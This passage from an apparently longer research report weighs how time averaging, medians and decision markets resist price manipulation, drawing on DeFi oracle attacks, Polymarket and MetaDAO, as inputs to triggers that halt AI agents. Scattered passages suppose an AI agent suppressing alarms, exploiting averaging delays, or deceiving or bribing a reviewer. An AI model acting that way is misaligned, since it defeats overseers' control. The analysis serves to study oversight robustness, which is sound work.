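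The totals for 2026 are also hard to interpret because they include losses from other causes. Carbon DeFi's figure of more than $630 million includes failures in the systems that carry messages between blockchains. Halborn's *Month in Review Top DeFi Hacks of February 2026* counts about $86 million in major thefts in January and $23.5 million in February, from all causes. The three 2026 price manipulations described above total about $15 million.

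A more serious problem is that these counts include only successes. Someone who tries to move a price and fails has no reason to announce the loss, and may look like any other unlucky trader. One apparent failure became public in November 2022, when a wallet that analysts linked to Eisenberg borrowed a large amount of a token called CRV from Aave and sold it. Many observers took this for an attempt to profit at Aave's expense, but the price rose and liquidators closed the position. Aave was still left with about $1.6 million in unpaid debt and suspended lending in 17 tokens, most of them thinly traded.

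Research on attack methods has the same bias. In *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*, Xiong, Liu and Li (2026) cite a study that identified nine methods from seven real attacks. Such a study can show how oracles fail but not how often, because it leaves out the oracles that nobody attacked and those that withstood an attempt.

Selection bias weakens the incidents' support for the view that cost keeps oracles safe. A theft enters the record because it made money, so the gain will exceed the cost in almost every recorded case, whether or not that view is right. A proper test would list all the oracles in use on a given date, estimate the cost of attacking each one and the possible gain, and check whether the ones that looked cheap to attack were the ones attacked later. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

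The record may also miss the failure that matters most for oversight, a successfully suppressed alarm. Thefts are noticed because money is missing, but a suppressed alarm can look like good news. In May 2021 TerraUSD, a token meant to be worth $1, fell to around 90 cents and then recovered. Its issuer credited the algorithm meant to keep the price stable, but according to the SEC, a trading firm called Tai Mo Shan had bought more than $20 million of the token. No automatic trigger was involved, but investors took the recovered price as evidence that the design worked. A year later TerraUSD collapsed, and investors in it and its sister token lost about $40 billion. Tai Mo Shan agreed to pay $123 million to settle with the SEC in December 2024, more than three years after the purchases.

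## Whether averaging over time and across sources protects a signal

Several of the programs that lost money to a false price had relied on the latest trade in a single market. Inverse Finance used an average, but over a window so short that a false price lasting seconds was enough. The two obvious remedies are to average over a longer period and to combine prices from more places. The evidence so far is better for averaging over time, although a longer average also delays a true alarm.

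### Whether a longer window costs more to corrupt

If arbitrageurs restore the true price after every false reading, the cost of manipulation should rise in proportion to the length of the window. Dai and colleagues cite *Oracles in Decentralized Finance* (Aspembitova and Bentley, 2022) for roughly this relationship. Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer had already questioned it with two results in *TWAP Oracle Attacks* (2022).

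They found that distorting one reading severely can cost less than distorting many readings slightly. A falsely high reading raises an arithmetic average in proportion to its size, without limit, but the manipulator's loss from a very large price move in a constant-product pool grows only with about the square root of the move. Making the averaging window four times as long would therefore only roughly double the cost of a severe distortion.

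Mackinga and colleagues also showed that a manipulator who colludes with the producer of two consecutive blocks can distort an average price at a cost orders of magnitude lower than earlier estimates. Arbitrageurs can correct a price only if the block producer includes their trades, so a colluding producer can keep them from taking the manipulator's money.

This result became more pressing in September 2022, when Ethereum changed how it chooses block producers. Under the new system, called proof of stake, validators deposit ether for a chance to produce blocks, and they learn up to 12.8 minutes ahead which blocks are theirs. ChainSecurity's *Why is Oracle Manipulation after the Merge so cheap?* (2022) calculated that a validator with 0.15% of all deposits, then worth about $35 million, would get two blocks in a row every 62 days on average. The deposit would earn its normal income in the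 meantime. Moving the pool's price would also take a large sum, but the validator would recover most of it, so the main barrier is again having enough capital.

The type of average also matters. The third version of Uniswap uses a geometric average, which multiplies *n* readings together and takes the *n*th root. ChainSecurity considers it much more resistant than an arithmetic average because outliers affect it less. False high readings do affect it less, but false low readings affect it more. Suppose four readings out of five are $100. If the fifth is $400, the arithmetic average is $160 and the geometric average about $132. If the fifth is $25, they are $85 and about $76. A geometric average therefore helps a lender who fears inflated collateral, but it makes a trigger that fires on a falling price easier to set off.

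### Uniswap's reply

Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister, researchers at Uniswap's development company, answered these concerns in *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake* in October 2022. They accepted that proof of stake had removed one of the main defences of a time-weighted average. They estimated how much money someone would need to move the 30-minute average price by 20% in a major pool of ether and digital dollars.

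Someone who controlled two consecutive blocks would need about $710 billion, far more than anyone could raise. With three blocks, they would need $978 million. Adams and colleagues call this "still prohibitively expensive", but most of that money could be recovered. The pool charged 0.05% per trade, so someone who put the money in and took it out again would lose about $1 million.

They expected a validator with 1% of deposits to get three blocks in a row about once every five months, and one with 10% to get them 181 times a month. The largest staking service, Lido, had around 30%. They call these frequencies a lower bound on the danger, since several short runs in the same half-hour can add up. They also argue that large validators would hold back because an attack would destroy users' trust in them. That is reasonable for a business that depends on staking income, but it gives little reason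 to expect the same restraint from an agent that wants one particular decision and does not care about its reputation afterwards.

Their main advice was to add wide-range liquidity, which is money available to trade at almost any price. To distort the price severely, a manipulator has to push it through ranges where hardly anyone normally trades, so even a small deposit there is expensive to overcome. They estimated that a deposit of about $1.2 million would add about $360 billion to the capital needed in the two-block case. Wide-range liquidity also seems to remain available in a crisis. When markets were volatile in July 2022, much of the money near the current price stopped being usable, but the wide-range money remained and the cost of manipulation barely fell.

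Wide-range liquidity protects much less against someone who controls more blocks, because they can hold a false price for longer, and that price can then be less extreme and never reach the outer ranges. Adams and colleagues concede that no arrangement of deposits solves the problem if one validator is large enough. Their figures also come from one of the most heavily traded pairs on the exchange. A pool for an obscure token would be far cheaper to move, and a market on the conduct of a single AI agent might be too.

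### Where these oracles stand in 2026

Euler, a lending program that had used Uniswap averages in all its markets, moved to replace many of them before Uniswap's estimates came out. *eIP 18* (Bentley and Czecker, 2022) proposed in early September that Euler switch to Chainlink wherever it offered a price and keep the averages for everything else. Michael Bentley later co-wrote the paper on attack costs. Euler made the switch, but one market soon had to return to the Uniswap average because, according to *Move newly activated assets price oracles to Chainlink*, Chainlink had scheduled its price for that token to end on October 12. An outside provider can withdraw a price at any time, while a pool keeps producing an average as long as people trade in it.

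Averages of this kind remain one option among several. When the security firm OpenZeppelin audited Euler's newer oracle code in 2024, the code supported Uniswap averages alongside Chainlink and other providers. It is unclear how common these averages still are. Bai and colleagues say they account for 60% of on-chain token pricing but give no source, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the view of Müller and colleagues that most oracles rely on outside data.

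Block producers have not launched the wave of attacks that people feared. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026), a study of how validators might gain from consecutive blocks, describes strategies that span several blocks as "not yet exploited at scale". The opportunity exists, since *Galaxy Era* (2025) reports a run of 11 blocks by the same validator and block-building firm in March 2024. The lack of large-scale attacks is only weak evidence that averages are safe, because programs such as Euler moved many of their markets to other oracles before anyone tried, which left less to steal.

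### Medians and capped readings

Adams and colleagues thought a median might do better than an average. A median is the middle reading when all are sorted by size, so it ignores false readings, however extreme, until they fill half the window. But at that point it jumps all the way to the false price, while an average would still be moving towards it. Doug Hoyte, who wrote a median oracle for Euler, described this drawback in *Median prices as alternative to TWAP*.

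A critic in the same discussion cited Mackinga and colleagues for the claim that a median is 50% cheaper to manipulate than an arithmetic average if the manipulator can hold a false price over many blocks. Hoyte partly agreed, saying that the median better resists someone who can briefly produce an extreme price, while the average better resists someone who can hold a slightly false price for a long time. His program calculates both a median and a geometric average and lets each application choose which to use.

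Another option is to cap how far each reading can differ from the one before. Adams and colleagues calculated that with a cap of about 2.5 times, someone would need to control 30 of the 150 readings in a half-hour window to move the average by 20%. A validator with 30% of all deposits would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of managing this in any given half-hour.

A cap makes the oracle slower to report a real jump. Few currencies move by a factor of 2.5 in 12 seconds, but a prediction market can go from 5 cents to 60 cents on one piece of news, and an oracle with this cap would need three readings to catch up. Caps can also cause errors of their own. In March 2026, a limit on how fast a token's reported price could rise caused the mispricing that forced $26 million of sales on Aave.

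*TWAP oracle extension to mitigate the risk of oracle manipulation under PoS* proposes a stricter guard, which stops updating the price if too many readings jump. One of its sample settings checks 28 readings and tolerates four outliers. A manipulator would have to corrupt at least 25 readings to get a false price accepted, but only five to freeze the price. The proposal explicitly prioritises safety over continuous service, which suits a lender that can refuse new loans until the price returns. But if an oversight trigger treated a frozen price as an unchanged one, a manipulator could suppress an alarm by corrupting those five readings.

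### Combining several markets

An oracle can also combine prices from several markets, as a mean or a median, and can give more weight to markets with more depth, meaning those that hold more money. Müller and colleagues calculated how much it costs to corrupt each kind of combination. They found that weighting by depth is best for a median whatever the size of the error, and for a mean when the error is small.

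The table applies their formulas to nine invented pools, each holding $10 million in dollars and tokens of equal value. It assumes nobody trades between the pools to bring their prices into line.

| Error in the combined price | Cost if the oracle uses the mean | Cost if it uses the median |
|---|---|---|
| 10% too high | $204,000 | $114,000 |
| 100 times too high | At most $279 million | $405 million |

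Moving the mean by a small amount costs more than moving the median, because the cheapest way to move the mean involves all nine pools, while five are enough to move the median. For a very large error, the mean is cheaper to move. After a pool's price has tripled, each further increase costs less than the one before, so it becomes cheaper to raise the mean by distorting one pool enormously, which cannot raise the median in the same way.

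When the true price is near the threshold, small errors are the more likely threat to a trigger, and the mean protects better against them. The median protects better against a faulty source, which can report any number without anyone losing money on a trade. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend the median, or a mean that drops the extreme values, when some of the markets might be broken.

If arbitrageurs do trade between the pools and keep their prices equal, the nine pools behave like one pool holding $90 million in dollars, and a 10% error costs $204,000 under either rule. Spreading the same money over more markets adds no protection, so an overseer who combines ten prediction markets on the same question should add up their depth rather than count them as ten independent opinions.

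### Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract

Polymarket tested both kinds of averaging with real money in its five-minute contract on whether Bitcoin rises. The contract has always settled on a price drawn from more than one exchange. Chainlink supplied the price. Several data firms each averaged the price across many exchanges, independent operators took the median of the firms' figures, and the network published the median of the operators' answers.

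Even so, traders seem to have changed results by buying or selling Bitcoin on Binance alone. Dai and colleagues explain that arbitrage keeps prices on the large exchanges within a few hundredths of a percent of one another, so moving the price on the biggest exchange can also move the combined price. A small move could be enough, because Bitcoin's price typically changed by only 0.066% in five minutes. The combined price covered many exchanges, but only at a single instant, and the traders knew exactly when that would be.

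The contract's launch on February 12, 2026 created a natural experiment. Dai and colleagues compared the next 56 days with 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket offered any contract of this kind. The late jump in Binance trading appeared only after the launch, as did the reversals, which undid about a tenth of the price change from the last ten seconds.

A broader change in Bitcoin trading might have produced the same contrast, so they also compared contracts within the 56 days. About 6% of contracts were priced between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, so a small push could still decide the result. The jump in trading was 3.9 times as large in these contracts as in the others, and about a quarter of the price change reversed.

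To identify manipulated contracts, they divided the net trading in each contract's last ten seconds by the typical amount in a ten-second interval earlier in the same contract. The median ratio was about 0.9. They classed 1,613 of the 16,073 contracts as manipulated, all with ratios above 16. Of these, 44% fell on weekends, compared with 27% of the rest, and such contracts were also more common overnight. Fewer people trade Bitcoin at those times, so a given sum moves the price further.

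Hedging, the most obvious innocent explanation for the large late Bitcoin trades, fits the evidence poorly. A dealer who has sold many contracts that pay out if Bitcoin rises might buy Bitcoin as protection, but has little left to hedge once a contract is almost certain to pay nothing or a full dollar. The large late trades often overturned results that had looked almost certain. Dealers' exposure also built up steadily over the five minutes, whereas the Bitcoin trades came in a burst at the end.

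### How much the manipulators made

The estimate of $8.2 million in profits is less secure than the evidence that manipulation took place. Dai and colleagues suspected 821 of 243,155 accounts because each had traded in at least five manipulated contracts and made at least $2,000 from them in total. This rule would select winners even if their profits were pure luck, and lucky accounts would also tend to break even elsewhere, as these did. The $7.6 million that ordinary traders lost does not independently confirm the estimate, because every dollar won on these contracts is lost by someone else.

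Press reports differ on the profits, with some giving $8.2 million and others $1.28 million. Bloomberg and other outlets covered the study in July 2026, when only earlier versions existed. The November version says the 821 accounts made $8.2 million before trading fees over the 56 days. It is unclear which accounts or contracts the $1.28 million figure covers, so it should not be read as a correction of the larger one.

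Late trading seemed to overturn a high share of near-certain results, but real news in the last ten seconds could also explain this, since it would cause both a burst of trading and a surprising result. The price reversals are better evidence of manipulation, because a price has no reason to bounce back after real news. But most of the late price change did not reverse, so some of it was probably ordinary trading.

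### What stopped the pushes

Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract attracted little manipulation, although it used the same settlement rule as the five-minute contract and had been popular since October 2025. Net trading rose by only about 7% at its close, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract, and Dai and colleagues found no effect on Bitcoin's price and no reversal. In their model, a longer contract gives Bitcoin more time to drift away from its starting price, so a push of a given size decides the result less often. A longer window would not help an oversight trigger when the true risk is close to the threshold.

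Averaging over time gave more protection. Polymarket announced a rule change on July 30, 2026, and from August 14 the contract settled on the average price over 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as much. The table compares the 79 days before the changeover began with the 79 days after it ended.

| | May 20 to August 6 | August 14 to October 31 |
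|---|---|---|
| Extra net trading in the last ten seconds, relative to 2025 | 30% | 13% |
| Near-certain results overturned when a large late push opposed them | 27% | 2.5% |
| Near-certain results overturned in other contracts | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit of 921 suspected accounts in manipulated contracts | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

The late trading that remained no longer moved Bitcoin's price measurably and was no heavier in contracts that were still undecided. Dai and colleagues also found little evidence that manipulators had spread their trades over the whole minute.

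The fall in profits overstates the effect of the change. The 921 accounts were chosen because they had made money before it, so their later results would have been worse anyway, since some of the earlier profits were luck. Only 323 of them were still trading afterward. There was also no comparison group that kept the old rule, and the press coverage in July may have scared some manipulators away. But the main effect follows from arithmetic, because ten seconds make up only a sixth of the average.

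Averaging over a minute may not be enough against a richer opponent. The suspected accounts had been making about $5,100 per manipulated contract in the spring, so they had no reason to continue once a push became several times less effective. An agent that valued a decision at $50 million could afford to hold a false price for the full minute. The Polymarket results show that averaging can make manipulation unprofitable when the stakes are small, but they don't show how long the window must be when the stakes are large.

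### What a longer window does to a true alarm

Suppose a price has stood at $100 for some time, and a trigger fires when the oracle's reading falls below $75. The table shows how long a real fall takes to fire the trigger, and how long a false price would have to last to do the same.

| | 5-minute average | 30-minute average | 5-minute median | 30-minute median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden true fall to $60 | 3 min 8 s | 18 min 45 s | 2 min 30 s | 15 min |
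| Sudden true fall to $70 | 4 min 10 s | 25 min | 2 min 30 s | 15 min |
| False price of $25 | 1 min 40 s | 10 min | 2 min 30 s | 15 min |
| False price of $74 | 4 min 48 s | 28 min 51 s | 2 min 30 s | 15 min |

With a window six times as long, a manipulator must hold the false price six times as long, but a true alarm also takes six times as long. The median responds sooner than the average to both true falls and later to the extreme false price. It is weaker in the last row, where a price only slightly below the threshold sets off the alarm in about half the time it takes with the average.

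Real delays can be longer than these. Bai and colleagues tested several oracles on 20 months of trading data. With a window of about five minutes, the time-weighted average price lagged a large conventional exchange by about ten minutes on average, the median price by nine and Chainlink by five. Individual delays varied widely. Part of the lag may come from the trading pool itself, whose price can trail the exchange before any averaging. Lengthening the window steadily increased both the delay and the pricing error.

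Their own oracle combines estimates from two windows of different lengths to predict where the price is going. It cut the average delay to about five and a half minutes, but followed brief false spikes more closely than a plain median did.

Averaging over time delays a signal, and the delay can be exploited. Objective Labs' *Oracle Policy for Euler DAO Markets* describes how Compound, a lending program, once rejected Chainlink's price for a token called UNI in favour of a slower Uniswap average. UNI's market price had risen and the average had not caught up, so someone borrowed UNI at the old value and sold it at the new one, leaving Compound with debts that nobody would repay. The borrower did not have to falsify any price. An AI agent could likewise exploit the minutes between a real failure and a halt that averaging has delayed.

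How much delay an overseer can accept depends on the decision. A developer can usually wait a day before releasing a model, so a trigger that approves releases could use a day-long average. But if an agent can do serious damage within minutes, a trigger for halting it might respond too late when the averaging window is long enough to make a false alarm expensive to cause.

An average of probabilities also protects better against a suppressed alarm than against a false one. Suppose an agent is halted when the oracle's arithmetic average of a market price over an hour exceeds 10%. If the true risk is 30%, someone would have to hold the price near zero for 40 minutes of every hour to suppress the alarm. If the true risk is 2%, holding the price near 100% for about five minutes would cause a false alarm. With a median, either attack would take about half an hour. An overseer who fears a missed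 disaster more than a needless halt might prefer the average, provided that a rival could not cause so many false alarms that the operators switched the trigger off.

### Tests that could settle the question

How the cost of manipulation grows with the length of the averaging window is still disputed, but a platform like Polymarket could measure it. Polymarket opens 288 five-minute Bitcoin contracts a day, so it could randomly assign them settlement windows of, say, 10, 60 and 240 seconds, and vary how much each account can bet. If late pushes on the price reappeared in the 60-second contracts once larger bets were possible, a richer manipulator could afford to overcome a minute of averaging.

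For averages computed on a blockchain, the records are already public. Researchers could check whether, since September 2022, pool prices have briefly become extreme more often during runs of consecutive blocks by a single producer than at other times. That would show whether block producers have tried to manipulate these averages and failed, or have hardly tried.

Neither test covers an agent that is willing to lose money. To test that case, experimenters could give someone a known budget to hold a false price, as in a test of Hanson and Oprea's argument, and vary the length of the averaging window. If the losses rose in proportion to the window, an overseer could make manipulation more expensive by lengthening the window for as long as the decision could wait. If the losses levelled off, lengthening the window beyond that point would only delay true alarms.

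## Markets that choose between actions

Most triggers respond to a single price, but in futarchy the prices in several decision markets determine which action is taken. Hanson intended futarchy for governments. Elected representatives would define and measure national welfare, and markets would select the policies that traders expected to increase it. He recalls in *Merkle's Futarchy* that he released his main paper on the idea in 2000, 13 years before its official publication.

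### How MetaDAO makes a decision

MetaDAO launched in November 2023, according to Blockworks' *MetaDAO is making markets into its government*. It measures success by the price of its own token, META. Anyone can submit a proposal, which contains a program instruction, such as a payment from the treasury. The software then opens two markets in META. In the pass market, people trade on the assumption that the proposal will pass, and in the fail market they assume it will not.

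When trading ends, the software compares the time-weighted average prices in the two markets. Helius' *Futarchy and Governance* describes the rules in early 2024, when trading lasted ten days and the pass average had to be more than 5% above the fail average. Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* describes a later version with three days of trading and a 3% threshold. If the proposal passes, the software carries out the instruction without anyone's approval.

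Delphi Digital gives sample prices of $1,100 for META in the pass market and $900 in the fail market. With a 3% threshold, the pass average has to reach $927, so the proposal passes if these prices hold.

Suppose a trader thinks META would be worth more than $1,100 if the proposal passed. The trader deposits $1,100 and receives 1,100 pass-dollars, redeemable only if the proposal passes, and 1,100 fail-dollars, redeemable only if it fails. The trader then spends the pass-dollars on one pass token.

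| What happens | What the trader ends up with | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal passes and META trades at $1,200 | One META | $100 gain |
| The proposal passes and META trades at $1,000 | One META | $100 loss |
| The proposal fails | The original $1,100 | None |

### Why a failed push costs so little

Decision markets cancel trades on a rejected action because nobody can find out which traders were right. If a company keeps its chief executive, no one can observe what its shares would have been worth after a dismissal.

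In an ordinary market, a manipulator who fails to hold a false price loses money to the traders who correct it. In a decision market, someone who bids up the pass price gets the money back, apart from any fees, if the proposal is rejected. They lose money on the overpriced tokens only if the proposal passes, which is the outcome they wanted.

Cancelling trades on the rejected option can even reward people for causing a bad decision they have no other stake in. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) gives the example of a manager choosing between two software developers, A and B. Each has a market on whether the project would finish on time if the manager hired them. A's price is 60 cents and B's is 80 cents, but an expert believes the true chances are 70% and 80%. B's price is already right, so the expert can profit only by correcting A's, and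 that trade counts only if the manager hires A. The expert therefore raises A's price to 70 cents and pushes B's below 70. The manager hires A, the worse developer, and cancels the expert's trades on B.

Suppose the market uses the logarithmic scoring rule from the audit example, with *b* set at $1,000. Correcting A's price earns the expert about $22 on average. Pushing B's price down to 69 cents would lose the expert about $31 if those trades counted, so the scheme would not be worthwhile. But the manager cancels those trades, so the expert loses nothing on them. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) credits the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm with showing that, in certain decision markets, even a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can gain from a worse outcome.

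Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, points out that these markets would probably also undervalue existential risks, because nobody settles bets if the world is destroyed. Traders comparing two ways to deploy an AI system would have little financial reason to mark down the one more likely to kill everybody.

### Whether people exploit cancelled trades

Teschner and colleagues tested this in two online experiments. They recruited Americans who do small paid tasks online, and turned away nearly half of the candidates for failing a test on the rules. Participants traded in two markets, one for each of two urns containing 100 balls. They knew whether each urn held 32 or 68 black balls. A computer's task was to draw a black ball using only the market prices. Each participant played eight rounds, and in about half of the market pairs, participants could profit by misleading the computer.

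In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone against an automated dealer. The table shows how often the worse urn ended up with the higher price, and how often the computer chose wrongly.

| How the computer chose | Worse urn had the higher price | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| It drew from both urns | 17.4% | Not applicable |
| At random | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| It favoured the higher price, with some randomness | 21.5% | 40.2% |
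| It always took the higher price | 21.8% | 21.8% |

People did mislead the computer when its choice depended on prices, but this made the information only slightly worse. In theory, adding some randomness to the choice should restore honesty, because a false price might then count. In practice, it did not measurably reduce manipulation and almost doubled the number of wrong choices.

In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs. Prices were about as accurate when the computer always followed them as when it chose at random. Teschner and colleagues conclude that a second trader eliminates manipulation. A second trader can certainly make manipulation riskier, by pushing B's price back up and profiting from the correction.

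But the data do not support so strong a conclusion. In rounds where manipulation could pay, always following the prices had an estimated effect close to zero on the combined error of the two prices, with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of about 10 points to an increase of about 9. In the first experiment, the equivalent effect was an increase of about 8 points, so the second experiment could have missed an effect just as large.

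The participants also earned only about $2.50 each and had no stake in which urn the computer chose. Teschner and colleagues accept that larger incentives might change the result, and two of them had earlier found manipulation in similar markets where traders had a stake in the decision.

A second trader cannot correct the price if the person distorting it trades last. The American Civics Exchange, which awarded cash prizes for trading on political outcomes, found that people were moving prices just before its monthly deadline, so it switched to a random closing time.

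### What a decision reveals

Another objection applies even if every trader is honest. A conditional price reflects how things tend to go when an organisation takes an action, which may differ from what the action causes. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight imagines Tesla's chair using two markets in the company's share price to decide whether to fire Elon Musk. If traders think the board would fire him only after discovering something terrible, they would expect a low share price after a dismissal, even if dismissing him would help the company.

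Critics of futarchy have also argued that a market can create this problem without any outside cause. In their example, someone proposes spending half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The bull would do slightly more harm than good, but traders believe the market approves such extravagant projects mainly in good times, so they treat approval as a sign of a strong economy.

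For example, suppose national welfare will be 100 in good times and 80 in bad times, which are equally likely, and the bull reduces it by 1. Traders expect the market to approve the bull in 80% of good times and 20% of bad times. Welfare then averages 95 when the market approves the bull and 84 when it does not, so the bull appears better by 11 points, even though its actual effect is to lower average welfare from 90 to 89.

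The belief can sustain itself because people with good news about the economy buy in the approval market, which makes approval more likely in good times, as everyone expected. A trader who ignored this and sold at 89 would lose an average of 6 points if the bull went ahead.

If an overseer let a market decide whether to pause an AI system, the same reasoning might lead traders to reject a pause that would help. They would expect pauses to happen mainly when something had gone badly wrong.

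Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that this bias exists but thinks organisations can avoid it. He argues that it arises only when information that comes out after traders set a price influences the decision.

He illustrates this with a game devised by Dynomight. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it is heads. The organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price, and its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads. They reveal which way B lands a day before the market closes. Until then, a B contract is worth nearly $1, because the organisers will flip B only if it always lands heads. When Bolton Bailey ran this game as a real market, traders priced B far above A, although A was more likely to land heads. The prices were right by the time the market closed.

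In a harder version, the decision comes at a random time, equally likely to be before or after the reveal. If traders expect B to have the higher price until the reveal, a B contract is worth about 74 cents. The organisers will therefore choose the wrong coin if they decide before the reveal.

As a remedy, Hanson suggests that organisers announce a decision just before they make it, and let people who know what the decision-makers know trade in the market. If the timing is uncertain, they can open a new market before each possible decision, with waiting as a third option.

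MetaDAO's averaging makes this advice harder to follow because prices from the first day count as much as prices from the last, so traders set part of the average before later news arrives. Averaging over a long period protects against a brief false price but can bring back the selection bias.

Hanson's remedy also doesn't fully resolve the bronze bull example, because the missing information there is what other traders know about the economy. If trading revealed all of that information before the decision, traders would learn nothing new from approval and the bias would disappear. Trading seems least likely to reveal it all when knowledge is widely scattered, which is when an organisation has most to learn from a market.

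Organisers could also decide some cases at random and cancel the trades in all the others. This removes the bias, but if trades counted in only 1% of cases, setting a false price would cost a manipulator a hundredth as much on average. Honest traders would tie up money in bets that were usually cancelled. An AI overseer using this method would sometimes have to halt a safe system, or leave a dangerous one running, by chance.

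### MetaDAO's record

The best-documented attempt to buy a decision took place in MetaDAO's first months. Ben Hawkins had missed its first fundraising round, so he proposed to buy 1,500 META for $50,000, or $33.33 each, when the token was trading at $55 to $60. The discount was worth about $32,500 to $40,000. Helius reports that Hawkins committed more than $250,000 to raising the pass price, but the proposal failed. His next proposal, to buy 500 META, also failed.

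In Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, MetaDAO's founder, known as Proph3t, says other people stopped Hawkins by selling to him. Hawkins bid about twice META's price at the time in the pass market, and the sellers expected to buy the tokens back more cheaply if the proposal passed.

The $250,000 that Solana Compass says Hawkins spent was the amount he committed, not the amount he lost. When the proposal failed, the software reversed his purchases in the pass market. The size of any loss he made does not appear to be public.

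Helius sees the episode as evidence that manipulation is difficult when other traders oppose it. It also notes that Proph3t failed to stop a proposal he thought the market was overvaluing, and that the investment firm Pantera Capital failed to win approval to buy $50,000 of META. Traders later rejected a $6 million sale of tokens at a discount of about 30–40%, according to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*. These cases suggest that insiders and wealthy buyers do not always get the outcome they want, but only Hawkins is known to have spent heavily to move a price.

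Helius also repeats Hanson's argument that even Bill Gates has only a fraction of the money in the whole market, but little of that money was trading META. In MetaDAO's early months, only about $100,000 to $500,000 changed hands in each proposal market, so someone with $10 million could have outspent everyone else. Rethink Priorities lists extremely rich people buying policies as one of futarchy's six main problems.

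The people who stopped Hawkins also earned nothing from their sales to him, because the software reversed both sides of each trade. This weakens Hanson and Oprea's argument, which relies on manipulators' losses to pay for better information. A reply in *Votes as buy orders*, a discussion of a related voting system, points out that nobody has a reason to commit money against a proposal that is almost certain to fail. Some of these proposals will therefore probably pass. One suggested remedy is to charge proposers 1% of the money they request, to discourage proposals with little chance of success.

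Other projects now use MetaDAO's markets to make larger decisions. In March 2026, holders of Ranger Finance's token proposed liquidating its treasury, alleging that the company had misstated its 2025 revenue. The proposal passed after three days of trading, and SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Liquidation Divides Opinions on Futarchic Markets* reports that $5.04 million left the treasury and trading pools. Supporters said this showed that decision markets can protect investors, while critics said the market had let uninformed traders cause a bad result. Ranger later closed and partly blamed the liquidation, according to SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down* (2026).

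In another case, a group that already held a large majority of a project's tokens won approval to buy out the other holders at $0.15 per token. According to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes*, the size of the group's stake made a fight unappealing to opponents. This suggests that a large holder can discourage the opposition needed to correct a false price, though it is not evidence that the price was false in this case.

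MetaDAO has tried to make its markets harder to move. Since late 2025, it has put part of each new project's trading pool into the project's decision markets, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. But the stakes are still modest. Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* puts MetaDAO's own treasury at about $1.25 million, so its record is weak evidence of what someone would do to win a decision worth $50 million. Someone could also buy a decision without being noticed, because the result would look like any other proposal that passed.

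### The argument that futarchy needs a gatekeeper

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, goes beyond the concern that well-funded traders could move prices. It examines systems like MetaDAO's, which judge proposals by their expected effect on a token's price, and argues that people who write proposals can make the pass price exceed the fail price without creating matching value for token holders. It concludes that such a system cannot be robust if it is both open to everyone and fully automatic.

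Some of the post's suggested defences change the market. The post suggests letting people who own no tokens bet against a proposal, which would bring in more money to oppose bad ones. It also recommends making decisions at random in some cases, to reduce selection bias.

The other defences require judgement. Someone has to reject vague proposals before trading starts, make sure proposers' promises are enforceable, and refuse proposals that rely on threats. These reviewers gain power, since they could let their own harmful proposals through and block other people's. The author says there may be a way to avoid relying on reviewers but does not know of one.

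One reply to the post argued that the danger is more theoretical than practical. If a proposal that took 1% or 2% of an organisation's value passed, holders would expect more like it, so they might value the token 5–10% lower in that case. Their selling would help to defeat the proposal.

The author agreed that this could offer some protection, but pointed out that much of it comes from selection bias, because traders treat approval as evidence that the organisation was already easy to exploit. Removing the bias would weaken the protection, but leaving it would let proposers exploit the bias in other ways. Many holders might also value their tokens well above the market price and so keep them even if they thought the proposal was harmful.

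If the author is right, decision markets cannot free AI oversight from its dependence on trusted people, because the markets themselves need a trusted reviewer. A market could still advise the reviewer by collecting information that no single person has. But to recognise an abusive proposal from a capable AI agent, the reviewer would need much of the skill and independence that the market was supposed to make unnecessary. The agent would also have a reason to deceive or bribe the reviewer, which might be cheaper than moving the price.

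### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Teschner and colleagues' second experiment needs repeating with more people. With about three times as many pairs, the repeat would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first experiment. Giving one trader a large budget and a stake in the decision would make the experiment more like a market with a well-funded AI agent.

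An organisation could measure selection bias by holding markets on many low-stakes proposals and then approving or rejecting a random share of them by lottery, without telling traders in advance which ones. If the conditional prices predicted a larger benefit than the randomly approved proposals produced, the difference would show how much the prices reflected information that approval reveals. If the difference disappeared when no new information came out between the last trades and the decision, that would support Hanson's reply.

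The gatekeeper argument would be harder to refute, because a system can survive for years before a capable opponent targets it. In a fair trial, independent teams with known budgets would submit proposals to a test organisation with no reviewers, and would be paid for every harmful proposal that passed. If well-funded teams kept failing, that would be good evidence that the market could work without a gatekeeper.

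## Sentiment scores, where no money need be lost

Someone who posts a false opinion online usually risks no money, so a signal built from posts or ratings lacks the main thing that makes a market price expensive to falsify.

### From posts to a score

To build a sentiment signal, a program collects posts, gives each one a score and combines the scores into an index. Kilian and Kleffmann (2026), in *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks*, did this with 623,360 posts and comments about three volatile stocks on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum for amateur traders. They scored each entry from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), first with a program that relies on a word list and then with a language model, which also judged whether the writer expected the share price to rise. They combined each day's scores in several ways, including these two:

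- **Plain index:** add up the scores and divide by the number of entries.
- **Vote-weighted index:** multiply each score by the entry's votes plus one, add up the results and divide by the total of those weights. An entry's votes are its upvotes minus its downvotes.

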